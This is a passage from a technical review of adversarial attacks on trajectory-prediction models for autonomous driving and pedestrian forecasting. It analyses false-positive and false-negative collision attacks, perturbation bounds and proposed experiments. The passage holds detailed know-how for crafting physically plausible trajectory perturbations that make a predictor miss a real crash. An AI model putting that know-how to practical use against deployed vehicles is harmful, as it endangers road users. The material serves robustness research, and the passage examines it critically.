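| Social-LSTM | 89.8% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 88.4% | 0.69% |
| Social-Attention | 82.7% | 86.4% | 59.7% | 81.3% | 0.70% |
| Social-GAN | 85.1% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 1.30% |
| D-Pool | 68.3% | 70.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 0.60% |

When perturbations computed for one neural network are applied to another, the collision rate averages 69%. Perturbations computed for Social-LSTM even caused slightly more predicted collisions in D-Pool than those computed for D-Pool itself, so the direct attack can't have found every possible collision.

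Social Forces, a hand-written model from the 1990s in which pedestrians repel each other, predicted no collisions before the attack and hardly any after it. Saadatnejad and colleagues attribute this to its explicit rule against collisions, and note that it is less accurate than the neural networks. The comparison also slightly favors Social Forces, because nobody computed perturbations specifically for it.

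Smoothing the histories helped only partly. When Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to each perturbed history before giving it to D-Pool, the collision rate fell from 88.0% to 61.6%. An attack that included the smoothing in its search raised it to 72.0%.

D-Pool was also retrained on a mixture of normal and attacked examples, with perturbations limited to 0.03 m instead of 0.2 m. Under this weaker attack, the original model's collision rate was 37.3%, about five times its clean rate. Retraining reduced it to 14.7%. Retraining with random noise instead left it at 36.1%, so the improvement evidently came from training on the specific perturbations that cause collisions. On clean data, retraining on attacks reduced the collision rate from 7.3% to 6.5% and increased the ADE from 0.57 m to 0.60 m. These results don't show how the retrained model would perform under the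 original 0.2 m limit.

### Minimum distance to the ego vehicle

The second objective replaces the neighbour's forecast with the ego vehicle's recorded future. Schumann and colleagues define the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \min_{t}\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\text{att}}^{k}(t) - y_{\text{ego}}(t)\rVert ,$$

the closest approach of each predicted trajectory to the ego vehicle, averaged over all $K$ trajectories. An attack minimises it. In the invented scene, the distances are:

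| Trajectory of the attacking vehicle | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 6.22 m | 4.76 m | 3.83 m | 3.83 m |
| Prediction A | 5.94 m | 3.84 m | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Prediction B | 4.76 m | 3.83 m | 6.22 m | 3.83 m |

A collision attack selects prediction A, which moves into the ego vehicle's lane, although prediction B has the larger displacement error. B scores the same as the true future because in both B and the true future, the two cars pass in separate lanes and are one metre apart lengthwise at the closest time step.

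As with hard attention, only the closest time step of each trajectory contributes to the gradient. If the clean forecast equals the true future, the search pulls the third predicted point from (30, 0) towards (29, 3.7), almost directly to the left, and the objective would not reward making the car brake.

The distance between two cars' centre points is only a rough guide to whether they touch. If the cars are 4.5 m long and 1.7 m wide and their centres are 3.83 m apart, they have about two metres of free space between them when side by side in neighbouring lanes, but overlap by about 0.7 m when one is behind the other in the same lane. To measure the result, Schumann and colleagues therefore draw a rectangle around each vehicle and report the share of the $K$ predicted trajectories in which the rectangles overlap at some time step.

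An attack can reduce the average distance between the predicted trajectories and the ego vehicle without increasing the share that collide. Suppose all 100 predicted trajectories pass 10 m from the ego vehicle. Moving each 2 m closer reduces the loss by 2 m and causes no collisions. Moving 15 of them all the way to the ego vehicle makes 15% collide but reduces the loss by only 1.5 m, so the search would select the first result. A function that levels off with distance, like the hyperbolic tangent in S-ATTack, might correct this by concentrating the attack on trajectories that already pass close by.

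### 1,024 simulated left turns

Schumann and colleagues tested this objective on L-GAP, in which 16 people in a driving simulator turned left either in front of or behind an oncoming autonomous vehicle. The autonomous vehicle, which always drove straight at constant speed, is the ego vehicle, and the turning car is the attacking vehicle. The experiment used 1,024 of these turns. For each one, the researchers chose the moment of prediction so that the ego vehicle could only just stop before the intersection, because a wrong forecast then could make a crash unavoidable.

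The attacked model was Trajectron++, which predicted 100 trajectories per scene over a horizon of 1.2 seconds. It was trained on nuScenes as well as L-GAP because L-GAP contains little besides left turns and waiting cars. The experiments included attacks on ADE and FDE, the collision attack, and an attack that hides a real collision.

Without an attack, 1.5% of the predicted trajectories collided with the ego vehicle. The table gives the collision rate under attack for the three versions already compared on ADE and a fourth that moves positions within Zhang and colleagues' speed and acceleration limits (the dataset limits).

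| Attack objective | Positions | Positions, with dataset limits | Acceleration and steering | Acceleration and steering, future constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| FDE | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| False positive collision | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

At best, the collision attack added about six colliding trajectories per thousand. In the second column, it produced slightly fewer collisions than no attack. In the last column, it did no better than attacks on ADE and FDE, which don't use the ego vehicle's position.

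Schumann and colleagues partly attribute the weak result to the left turn. To mislead the model, the attack has to make it predict a sharper or wider turn than the real one, and a much wider turn misses the oncoming vehicle. This also explains why the attacks on ADE and FDE caused more predicted collisions when the future constraint limited them. The smaller errors left more of the forecasts in the ego vehicle's path.

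The short horizon might also play a part, but it can't be the main reason. At constant speed, a car covers its stopping distance in half the time it needs to stop. For a car at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s², this is about 1.2 seconds, so the ego vehicle would reach the intersection just as the forecast ends. However, in the attack that hides a collision, the altered car really did hit the ego vehicle within the same 1.2 seconds in more than 70% of scenes.

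The search may have failed to bring the forecasts closer to the ego vehicle, or it may have brought them closer without making the rectangles overlap. The minimum distance before and after the attack would distinguish these cases, but it is not among the eight measures Schumann and colleagues report. Until someone checks this distance, the 2% rate is weak evidence that Trajectron++ resists collision attacks. In a later version of the work, Schumann and colleagues test two predictors on several datasets and report significant increases in collision rates.

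The average also doesn't show how the collisions are distributed. A rate of 2% could mean that two of the 100 trajectories collide in every scene, or that all 100 collide in about 20 scenes and none in the rest. A planner might ignore two colliding trajectories out of 100 but would probably brake if all 100 collided. For the same reason, the 2% isn't comparable to the 88% that S-ATTack reached on D-Pool, which is the share of cases with at least one collision. By that measure, two colliding trajectories in every scene would be a rate of 100%.

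Some of the 1.5% may be correct predictions, because L-GAP contains several recorded collisions. A false positive rate should exclude those scenes.

### When a predicted collision is an error

Two forecasts can collide even if each is good on its own. Weng and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy road. Either it pushes in and the others slow down, or it waits and they keep their speed. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely, and a model predicts the merging car and the car behind it separately. Each car then correctly goes first in half of its predicted trajectories. But if the trajectories are paired at random, both cars go first in a quarter of the pairs and collide.

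According to Schumann and colleagues, most trajectory predictors, roughly speaking, use everyone's past motion but forecast each road user independently. Many pedestrian models do forecast everyone together, but Weng and colleagues point out that researchers usually train and score them one person at a time. If a model makes 20 forecasts of a scene, the usual score takes the best one for each person, even if different people's best results come from different forecasts. *Joint Metrics Matter* instead averages the error over everyone in each forecast before choosing the best one. In *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024), separate prediction does well on displacement error, which counts each road user's best trajectory, but poorly on collision rate.

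When Weng and colleagues added the joint error to AgentFormer's training, the average collision rate fell by 16% compared with the previous best method. So some of the collisions that S-ATTack exploits probably come from how developers train the models. Training doesn't explain D-Pool's increase from 7% to 88%, because the attack didn't change how D-Pool was trained. Running S-ATTack on AgentFormer trained with and without the joint error would show whether consistent forecasts are also harder to attack.

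Collision rates also depend on how crowded the scene is. If a forecast has a 1% chance of colliding with each neighbour, independently of the others, its chance of colliding with at least one of them is 5% with five neighbours and 18% with twenty. An attacker also has more collision points to choose from in a crowded scene. Comparisons between datasets should therefore at least report the number of neighbours.

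The results also depend on the definition of a collision. S-ATTack counts one when the centres of two people are within 0.2 m of each other, which is very strict, since an adult's shoulders are more than twice that wide. It checks this distance only at the predicted time steps, which are 0.4 seconds apart in the usual ETH and UCY setup. Two people walking towards each other at 1.3 m/s each get about a metre closer in that time, so they could pass straight through each other without registering as a collision. Weng and colleagues use the same distance but also check the lines between successive positions, which catches such cases.

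An attack also changes the history, so a collision warning that would be wrong for the original history may be reasonable for the new one. If a pedestrian's last observed position moves 0.2 m sideways, the person seems to be stepping sideways at 0.5 m/s. Saadatnejad and colleagues have a good answer, which is that people rarely walk into each other, whatever they were doing a moment ago, so a predicted collision is implausible for almost any history. This is less convincing for the first few time steps, when there is little time to react, and they leave the first two steps out of one of their analyses for this reason.

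It doesn't apply to collisions with the ego vehicle. The planner needs a forecast of what will happen if the ego vehicle continues on its present course, and sometimes the correct forecast is a crash. A predictor that never forecast a collision would have no false positives but would be useless as a warning system. If the attacking vehicle's perturbed history shows it drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane, predicting a collision may be correct.

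Schumann and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring that the car can still drive close to its recorded path after the perturbation. This leaves at least one safe future possible, but a crash may also be possible. If two of 100 equally likely trajectories collide, the model is forecasting a 2% chance of a crash, and a single safe outcome doesn't prove it wrong. To show that such warnings are false, a tester would need to collect many histories like the perturbed one and find that clearly fewer than 2% of them ended in a collision.

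## False negative collision attacks: making the model miss a crash that will happen

In a false negative collision, the forecast shows the attacking vehicle passing safely, but the vehicle then drives into the ego vehicle. Schumann and colleagues (2025) proposed an attack objective for this failure. In their experiments on L-GAP, the attacking vehicle hit the ego vehicle in 71% to 74% of scenes, but only about 2% of the predicted trajectories contained a collision.

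### Why the attack also changes the future

A forecast can only miss a crash that happens, and recorded traffic contains very few crashes. An attack that changes only the history therefore has almost nothing to hide. (Zhang and colleagues could hide a lane change because the recorded car was making one.) Schumann and colleagues let the search perturb the attacking vehicle's future as well:

$$\tilde{Y}_{\text{att}} = Y_{\text{att}} + \delta_Y .$$

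This fits the threat model of Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary controls the attacking vehicle's whole trajectory and so can choose what the vehicle does after the forecast. Yin and colleagues had already used the recorded future in an attack, but only to make the altered history connect smoothly to it.

The altered past and future also have to fit together. In the most realistic version of the attack, the search changes the car's acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature of its path by at most 0.05 per metre at each time step. A vehicle model then computes the positions in order, so a change to the past also changes the position, speed and heading from which the future starts. There is no limit on how far the altered future can be from the recorded one, since the car has to leave its recorded path to hit anything.

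### The two terms

The loss adds two distances, and the attack minimises their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FNC}} = \min_{t}\,\lVert \tilde{y}_{\text{att}}(t) - y_{\text{ego}}(t)\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat{\tilde{y}}^{k}_{\text{att}}(t) - \hat{y}^{k}_{\text{att}}(t)\bigr)\Bigr\rVert .$$

Here $\tilde{y}_{\text{att}}$ is the path that the attacking vehicle drives after the perturbation, $\hat{y}_{\text{att}}$ is the forecast from the recorded history, and $\hat{\tilde{y}}_{\text{att}}$ is the forecast from the altered one. The first term brings the car as close as possible to the ego vehicle at one time step. It has the same form as the false positive objective, but with the driven path in place of the forecast. The second term keeps the average forecast close to what the model would have predicted without the attack. (The 0.9 m limit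 on past positions also applies.)

The second term is a targeted attack with the model's own clean forecast as the target, an idea Schumann and colleagues credit to Tan and colleagues. In a 2024 master's thesis, an early version of Schumann and colleagues' work, Hagenus explains that the recorded future would be a less suitable target because the attack would also have to correct the model's ordinary errors. Hagenus also explains that the second term has no hard limit because the model's forecasts are random samples, and the search could become unstable if some of them fell outside the limit.

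In the invented scene, the clean forecast is correct if the car drives straight on. Suppose the car instead follows the path of prediction A and drifts left into the ego vehicle's lane. The table compares a model that misses this drift with one that predicts it.

| Path driven | Forecast | Closest approach to ego vehicle | Shift of forecast | Loss | ADE against recorded future | ADE against driven path |
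|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 3.83 m | 0 | 3.83 m | 0 | 0 |
| A | Straight | 1.00 m | 0 | 1.00 m | 0 | 1.83 m |
| A | A | 1.00 m | 1.83 m | 2.83 m | 1.83 m | 0 |

The missed collision in the second row has the lowest loss, as intended. But the third row also has a lower loss than the starting point, even though its forecast is perfect and would warn the ego vehicle. So a falling loss doesn't show that the attack has hidden a collision.

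The second term also compares only averages. If half of the predicted trajectories moved 2 m left and the other half 2 m right, the average would stay the same, even if one group now collided with the ego vehicle. A tester should therefore check how many predicted trajectories collide, as Schumann and colleagues do.

### Results on L-GAP

Schumann and colleagues ran this attack in three versions, each with two ways of limiting the past positions. Where the two limits gave different results, the table shows both as a range.

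| Version | Driven futures that collide | Predicted trajectories that collide | ADE against recorded future (m) | FDE against recorded future (m) | Largest change to a past position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | not reported | 1.5% | 0.115 | 0.283 | – |
| Positions | 73.6–74.1% | 1.9–2.0% | 0.562–0.598 | 1.020–1.085 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Positions, with dataset limits | 70.9% | 1.9–2.0% | 0.878–0.933 | 1.586–1.685 | 0.45–0.48 |
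| Acceleration and steering | 72.3% | 1.8% | 0.105–0.123 | 0.198–0.222 | 0.05–0.07 |

Only the last version describes motion a car could perform. The altered histories in the other two require average accelerations of 36 m/s² or more. In one scene shown in the thesis, the position attack moved only one future point onto the ego vehicle's path, so the car would have had to jump there and back. Moving one point is enough to lower the loss because its first term counts only the closest time step.

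In the acceleration and steering version, the ADE was 0.105 m to 0.123 m, compared with 0.115 m without an attack, and the FDE fell by 22% to 30%. By these scores, the model was about as accurate as usual or slightly better, although nearly three quarters of the cars drove into the ego vehicle. The scores compare the forecast with the recorded future, which the car no longer follows. Measuring ADE against the path the car actually drove would have revealed the error, as in the second row of the invented example. This would rank as the weakest of the four attacks in a test that reports only the usual ADE.

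The first row is missing the share of recorded futures that collide without an attack, which is probably small. The clean forecasts are on average 11.5 cm from the recorded futures, and only 1.5% of the forecasts collide. If most recorded futures collided, many of the forecasts would too. The attack therefore seems to create nearly all of these collisions.

### Worse than a false alarm?

Schumann and colleagues argue that failing to predict a collision is far more dangerous than predicting one that won't happen. A false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily, but if the model misses a real collision, the vehicles may be too close for the ego vehicle to avoid the crash once it recognises the danger. In the L-GAP scenes, the collision happened within 1.2 seconds of the forecast.

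This is convincing for a single event, although braking for no reason on a busy road can also cause a crash. It is less clear which attack poses the greater risk overall. An attacker can cause a false alarm just by driving a little oddly, then leave unharmed and repeat it, whereas exploiting a missed collision requires crashing a car. Someone willing to do that may not need to mislead a predictor, because swerving at the last moment would work against a human driver too.

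The experiment also leaves out the ego vehicle's response. Cao et al. showed that prediction errors can pass through planning and control and cause a collision, but L-GAP's ego vehicle follows its recorded path. A real one would make new forecasts as the other car began to move. If it recognised the danger after half a second, it would have 0.7 seconds left to brake. At 15 m/s, the lowest speed implied by the simulator settings in the thesis, braking at 6 m/s² would slow it to 10.8 m/s and remove about half of its kinetic energy. That may not prevent the crash, but it would make it less severe than a single forecast suggests.

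### Did the altered history deceive the model?

Schumann and colleagues conclude that their attack deceived the model into a false sense of safety. The abstract of their later version still describes the model as unable to detect potential collisions. Neither version addresses the objections below.

The second term of the loss is zero if the attack leaves the history alone, because the model then makes its usual forecast. If the search perturbs positions, it can also minimise the first term without changing the history, by moving a future point onto the ego vehicle. The best attack on positions is therefore a normal history followed by a sudden change of course after the forecast. The search did worse, moving past positions by more than 40 cm and raising the ADE to at least 0.562 m, although the objective was to keep the forecast unchanged. This is probably because random sampling makes even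 two forecasts from the same history differ slightly, and the gradient of a distance is equally large however small the distance is.

With acceleration and steering, changing the history can help a little by giving the car a better starting position or speed for the crash. But the changes averaged only 2 cm to 3 cm per position, and the forecast hardly moved. Most of these collisions would probably also occur with the recorded history.

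This makes the objective a strange test of robustness, because the usual remedy of making the model less sensitive to its input wouldn't help. A model that completely ignored small perturbations would do well against every other attack in this literature, but here it would keep the second term at zero and let the attacker concentrate on causing the crash.

The same history can lead to a safe future or a collision, and the attacker chooses between them after the model has made its prediction, so no forecaster can know the outcome from the past alone. As with false alarms, the right probability depends on how often drivers with such a history collide. The model's 1.8% is too low if such histories often end in a crash, but it may well be too high for ordinary traffic.

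The scenes make this explanation more plausible. Schumann and colleagues describe them as 1,024 left turns, but the thesis, which reports the same results, counts only 53 in which the car was turning and 973 in which it was standing still. (These add up to 1,026, and the thesis doesn't explain the difference.) Even if all 53 turning cars collided, about 70% of the stationary ones must have collided too. So in most of these crashes, the model was given a waiting car and sensibly predicted that it would more or less keep waiting.

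It isn't clear how so many waiting cars reached the ego vehicle. With 2 m/s² of extra acceleration, a car at rest covers only about 1.4 m in 1.2 seconds, so unless it was about to pull away anyway, it must have been standing almost in the ego vehicle's path. The reported measures don't include the distance between the two vehicles, so the cause could also be an error in how the attack applies its limits or counts collisions. The three versions differ greatly in how freely they can move the car, but their collision rates are within about three percentage points of each other, which suggests that the rate depends mostly on how close the vehicles were at the start.

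If the vehicles were that close, the collisions are evidence of a thin safety margin more than of a bad forecast. Some thin margins are unavoidable. Two oncoming cars, each 1.7 m wide and centred in a 3.5 m lane, pass with 1.8 m between them. Either car could cross that gap in just under a second by accelerating sideways at 4 m/s². A planner that braked for every collision another driver could cause would be unable to use an ordinary two-lane road. But a planner can slow down or leave more room where the risk is higher, such as when a car is waiting to turn across its path.

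### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Schumann and colleagues do not report collision rates for random changes of the same size or for an attack that leaves the history unchanged. Four additional experiments would show how much of the result is due to the forecast.

1. *Keep the recorded history and search only for a colliding future.* If about 72% of the cars still collide, the altered history contributed nothing. If the rate drops sharply, the changes to the past matter after all, though perhaps only because they give the car a better start.

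2. *Change the acceleration and steering at random, within the same limits.* Each scene should get one constant random push, because independent changes at every time step would largely cancel out. If many of these cars collide, the scenes leave so little room that the attack barely needs to search.

3. *Keep the colliding future and vary the history that leads to it.* Some of these histories should give early signs of the manoeuvre, such as the car starting to creep forward. If the model warns of a collision for these but not for the attack's history, the attack is hiding evidence that the model would otherwise use. If it never warns, a separate classifier could try to tell from the histories alone which cars will collide. If the classifier succeeds, the evidence exists and the predictor is missing it. If several good classifiers fail, there may be nothing to detect.

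4. *Make a new forecast every 0.1 seconds while the car drives into the collision.* The time at which the model first gives the collision a substantial probability shows how much warning the ego vehicle gets. A simple rule that extends the car's current speed and acceleration would provide a baseline. If the neural network warns later than this rule, its forecast is at fault. If both warn at the same time and it is already too late to stop, the ego vehicle needs more room or a lower speed.

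The first experiment takes the least work, since it only requires switching off the perturbation of the past, so I would run it before the others.

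## Limits on the perturbation and what counts as the correct prediction

Without a limit on the perturbation, most attack objectives have trivial solutions. The straight-line rule from the discussion of displacement error turns a shift of 0.1 m into a final error of 1.3 m, and a shift of 100 m into 1.3 km. A neural network would also make an absurd prediction for a car that jumps across the map, but a tester would learn nothing from it.

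Limits should keep the perturbed motion drivable by a real car and keep the recorded future a fair standard for judging the forecast. A limit can achieve the first without the second. For example, if the perturbation makes a waiting car pull away, a real car could drive that motion, but a good model should no longer predict the recorded future, in which the car keeps waiting.

### Position bounds

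The simplest limit is a maximum distance that each past position may move. Zhang and colleagues set it at 1 m, based on the widths of a lane and a car, and Schumann and colleagues get 0.9 m from a slightly narrower lane. Both calculations assume that the car drives in the middle of its lane, so a car that is already 0.5 m off centre could end up 0.5 m over the line. The same limit also applies forwards and backwards, where lane width is irrelevant.

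A position bound does little to keep the motion drivable if the dataset has many samples per second. Acceleration along any direction follows from three successive positions, so a perturbation changes it by

$$\Delta a(t) = \frac{\delta(t+1) - 2\,\delta(t) + \delta(t-1)}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. If each position may move by at most $b$, the worst case is a zigzag with $\Delta a = 4b/\Delta t^2$:

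| Position bound | 2 samples per second | 5 samples per second | 10 samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16 m/s² | 100 m/s² | 400 m/s² |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s² | 20 m/s² | 80 m/s² |

An ordinary car can reach an acceleration of about 6 m/s², so a 1 m bound permits motion the car could not produce at any of the three sampling rates. A 0.2 m bound keeps the added acceleration moderate at two samples per second, but not at five or ten.

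This makes the 0.2 m experiment of Zhang and colleagues one of their more convincing results, because Apolloscape has two samples per second. ADE still rose by 86% with the 0.2 m bound, more than a third of the rise with the 1 m bound. The increase in FDE dropped from 206% to 80%, the average lateral deviation from 2.49 m to 1.31 m, and the share of deviations above half a lane width from 53.6% to 27%.

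If an attack moves the last position 0.2 m forward and the one before it 0.2 m back, the straight-line rule's forecasts shift by 1.6 m on average over an Apolloscape horizon. The three neural networks had an average clean ADE of 1.88 m, and 86% of that is also about 1.6 m. The networks therefore seem about as sensitive to small perturbations as a rule that extends the car's latest speed. This sensitivity is a weakness if the car was only wobbling, but reasonable if the car actually sped up.

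### Statistical bounds

The limits of Zhang and colleagues on how the car moves, three standard deviations either side of the mean, cover five quantities. Calculated from all trajectories in the test dataset, the maximum values are:

| Quantity | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 21.1 | 20.8 | 17.2 |
| Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | 9.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
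| Rate of change of longitudinal acceleration (m/s³) | 16.8 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Rate of change of lateral acceleration (m/s³) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The limits on how quickly acceleration can change rule out the fastest zigzags. Going from the strongest permitted acceleration to equally strong braking takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, so a history of two or three seconds can contain one or two such swings. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' observation that their perturbed trajectories change acceleration unusually often.

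Each quantity has its own limit, although what a car can do depends on its speed. A car with speed $v$ on a path with curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the turning radius) has a lateral acceleration of $v^2\kappa$. At 10 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a turning radius of 107 m or more. At 1 m/s, it permits a radius of just over 1 m, which no ordinary car can manage. The same limit is too strict for normal turns, since taking a corner with a 10 m radius at 5 m/s requires 2.5 m/s².

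Cao et al. criticise the use of dataset statistics because the largest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can do. This is a good argument against using a dataset's extremes, but it doesn't apply directly to the nuScenes limit in the table, which is 2.6 m/s². Their measurements support a different objection, that the attack's rule allows slow cars to turn too sharply. When they ran this attack on nuScenes, 9% to 14% of the perturbed histories broke a limit on curvature.

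Yin and colleagues also re-implemented the attack and found that about 10% of the histories required accelerations above 6 m/s², which the Apolloscape limit would allow but the nuScenes limit would not.

### Perturbing acceleration and steering

Instead of moving positions and checking the result, an attack can perturb the acceleration and curvature and let a vehicle model calculate the positions. The model keeps track of the car's position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$. In the version that Schumann and colleagues use, with a prime marking each value one time step later,

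$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} + v'\,\Delta t \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta' \\ \sin\theta' \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first equation updates the speed. The second turns the car by $\kappa$ radians for each of the $v\,\Delta t$ metres it covers. The third moves the car in the new direction at the new speed.

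Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 m/s, sampled ten times per second, and an attack adds 2 m/s² of acceleration and a leftward curvature of 0.05 per metre. After one step, the speed is 10.2 m/s and the heading has turned by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). The car is 1.02 m forward and 0.05 m left of its starting point, instead of 1.00 m straight ahead. After three steps, it is 3.10 m forward and 0.32 m left. The displacement builds up gradually, and the path stays smooth.

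Datasets often contain only positions, so the attack first runs the model backwards to recover the controls:

$$a = \frac{v'-v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta'-\theta}{v\,\Delta t}.$$

The backward calculation also shows how a car would have to move to produce the attacked positions. If an attack moves one position of the same car 0.2 m forward, the apparent speeds are 10, 12, 8 and 10 m/s. The car would have to accelerate at 20 m/s², brake at 40 m/s² and accelerate at 20 m/s² again, all within half a second.

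In each round, the attack adds its perturbation to the recorded controls, runs the vehicle model from the first recorded state, and gives the resulting history to the predictor. Since the vehicle model is differentiable, the gradient for a control $u(s)$ at time step $s$ follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u(s)} = \sum_{t>s} \left(\frac{\partial \tilde{x}(t)}{\partial u(s)}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{x}(t)},$$

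where $\tilde{x}(t)$ is the perturbed position. The sum covers all later positions because a car that accelerates now will be further along at every later step.

PGD then clips the perturbation to the permitted range. Schumann and colleagues take their ranges, 2 m/s² and 0.05 per metre, from Cao et al. They also keep the resulting acceleration within the dataset's extremes and the turning radius above 5 m.

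These limits don't guarantee a drivable path, because the model doesn't account for tyre grip. At 15 m/s, a curvature of 0.05 per metre requires a lateral acceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide even on a dry road. Limiting $v^2\kappa$ as well as $\kappa$ would prevent this.

### AdvDO

AdvDO (Cao et al.) applies this idea to nuScenes, which has only two positions per second, too few to estimate steering reliably. The method therefore first reconstructs a denser path. It draws straight lines between the recorded positions, calculates the controls, and adjusts them until the path is physically plausible and still passes close to the recorded positions.

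The attack itself runs 30 rounds of PGD on the controls to increase ADE. Three penalties discourage it from driving close to other road users, leaving the recorded path and exceeding physical ranges. The penalty for a position at distance $d$ from the recorded path is

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon} - \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right) + 0.5, \qquad \epsilon = 1\ \text{m}.$$

The penalty is zero at the recorded position, 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m, so it does not rise sharply at 1 m. Its weight is only 0.1. If it applies to each position separately, a second metre of displacement changes the objective by less than 0.1, while an extra metre of ADE changes it by 1. AdvDO may therefore have had more room than the attack of Zhang and colleagues, whose 1 m bound is strict.

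Cao et al. compared AdvDO with that earlier attack, which they call "search", and with a corrected version of it that uses realistic physical limits and bounds the curvature directly. They tested two versions of AdvDO, one that fixes the car's state at the start of the history and one that fixes it at the moment of prediction. The table gives the ADE in metres on the 150 nuScenes validation scenes.

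| Predictor | Clean | Search | Search, corrected | AdvDO, end fixed | AdvDO, start fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

For AgentFormer with a map, the search attack raised the ADE by 28%, but 10% of its histories broke the curvature limit. The corrected version had no violations and raised the ADE by only 3%. AdvDO, also without violations, raised it by 85%, so the 3% result alone would have greatly overstated the model's robustness to realistic attacks.

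The corrected attack's small effect is therefore due more to the search than to the model. One likely reason is that the search attack shrinks the entire perturbation by a single factor until every limit holds, so tight limits can leave almost nothing of it. AdvDO clips only the controls that exceed their range. Its looser position limit probably helped too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the better search.

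AdvDO's histories also seem more natural. Cao et al. showed 50 of them to five people with driving licences, who each judged, on average, that 2.2 broke traffic rules. A measure of the estimated effect of the attacking vehicle's altered behaviour on nearby road users' plans rose by 2.33 under the search attack and by 1.34 under AdvDO. In one illustration, the search attack makes a car that was driving straight swerve to the left.

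### One objective under four sets of limits

The ADE attacks of Schumann and colleagues on L-GAP show most directly how much a result depends on the limits, because they used the same model, scenes and objective. The table includes the results already mentioned, the result for the version with statistical bounds, and the ADE that their FDE attack reached under the same limits.

| What the attack may do | ADE, attack on ADE (m) | ADE, attack on FDE (m) | Largest change to a past position (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
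|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean) | 0.115 | – | – | 0.5 |
| Move positions within 0.9 m | 4.045 | 3.983 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| Same, with statistical bounds | 3.073 | 2.283 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Change acceleration and steering | 1.030 | 1.059 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| Same, with the future constrained | 0.250 | 0.581 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

(The last two columns are for the attack on ADE.)

The histories produced by the first two attacks require average accelerations of about five times gravity. Schumann and colleagues point out that a simple filter could detect them, and attribute much of the loss in accuracy to inputs that are physically impossible and far outside the training data. The size of the displacement doesn't explain the loss, since the attack on acceleration and steering moved positions slightly further than the first attack (0.84 m against 0.77 m) but caused only a quarter as much error.

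Statistical bounds barely reduced the accelerations. Schumann and colleagues think this is mainly because the bounds are absolute and don't limit how far the motion may depart from the original. They also caution that L-GAP contains several collisions, whose extreme accelerations and curvatures loosened the bounds, and suggest using quantiles instead. The collisions may not be the full explanation. A limit of three standard deviations would permit an average of 49 m/s² only if the standard deviation were at least about 16 m/s², and the unperturbed histories average only 0.5 m/s². A few collisions among a thousand drives would hardly raise the standard deviation that much, though they could easily set the dataset's maximum. Either way, this result shouldn't count against statistical bounds on other datasets, where the limits were much tighter.

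The drop from 3.07 m to 1.03 m may be specific to L-GAP as well, since nearly all the attacked cars were standing still. A position attack can move a standing car sideways, but the vehicle model can't, because a car at zero speed doesn't turn, whatever its curvature. The gap between the two kinds of attack could be smaller for moving cars.

The last row understates the worst case. Under identical limits, the attack on FDE reached an ADE of 0.581 m, more than twice what the attack on ADE itself found, so the worst ADE must be at least that high. The penalty that enforces the limits may have weakened the ADE attack, since it takes effect well before the car reaches the 0.9 m limit. With constrained futures, the attack can therefore raise the ADE at least fivefold, not just double it.

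### When the recorded future is no longer the right answer

ADE compares the forecast from the perturbed history with the path that followed the original history. This is a fair test only if a car with the perturbed history could still follow that path and would be reasonably likely to do so.

Schumann and colleagues give the example of an attacker who plans to turn left but wants the ego vehicle to predict otherwise. If the perturbed history leaves the attacker's car in a state from which it cannot turn left, the model is right to predict that it won't. ADE still counts this prediction as a large error because the car turned left in the recorded data.

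A modest perturbation can change the path a car would actually follow. A car that follows a curve with a 15 m radius at 10 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 6.7 m/s². If the perturbation raises its speed to 11.5 m/s, the car would need 8.8 m/s² to stay on the curve. This is close to the limit of its tyres, so it will run wide unless it brakes first.

An attack can also leave the recorded future possible but make it unlikely. In the invented scene, suppose the history has two samples per second and an attack moves the car's last two positions 0.5 m and 1 m to the left. The car now seems to drift left at 1 m/s, so prediction A, in which it enters the ego vehicle's lane, is a sensible forecast, although its ADE is 1.83 m. To be back in the middle of its lane one second later, as in the recording, the car would have to accelerate to the right at 4 m/s² and would cross the middle at 3 m/s, which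 few drivers would do.

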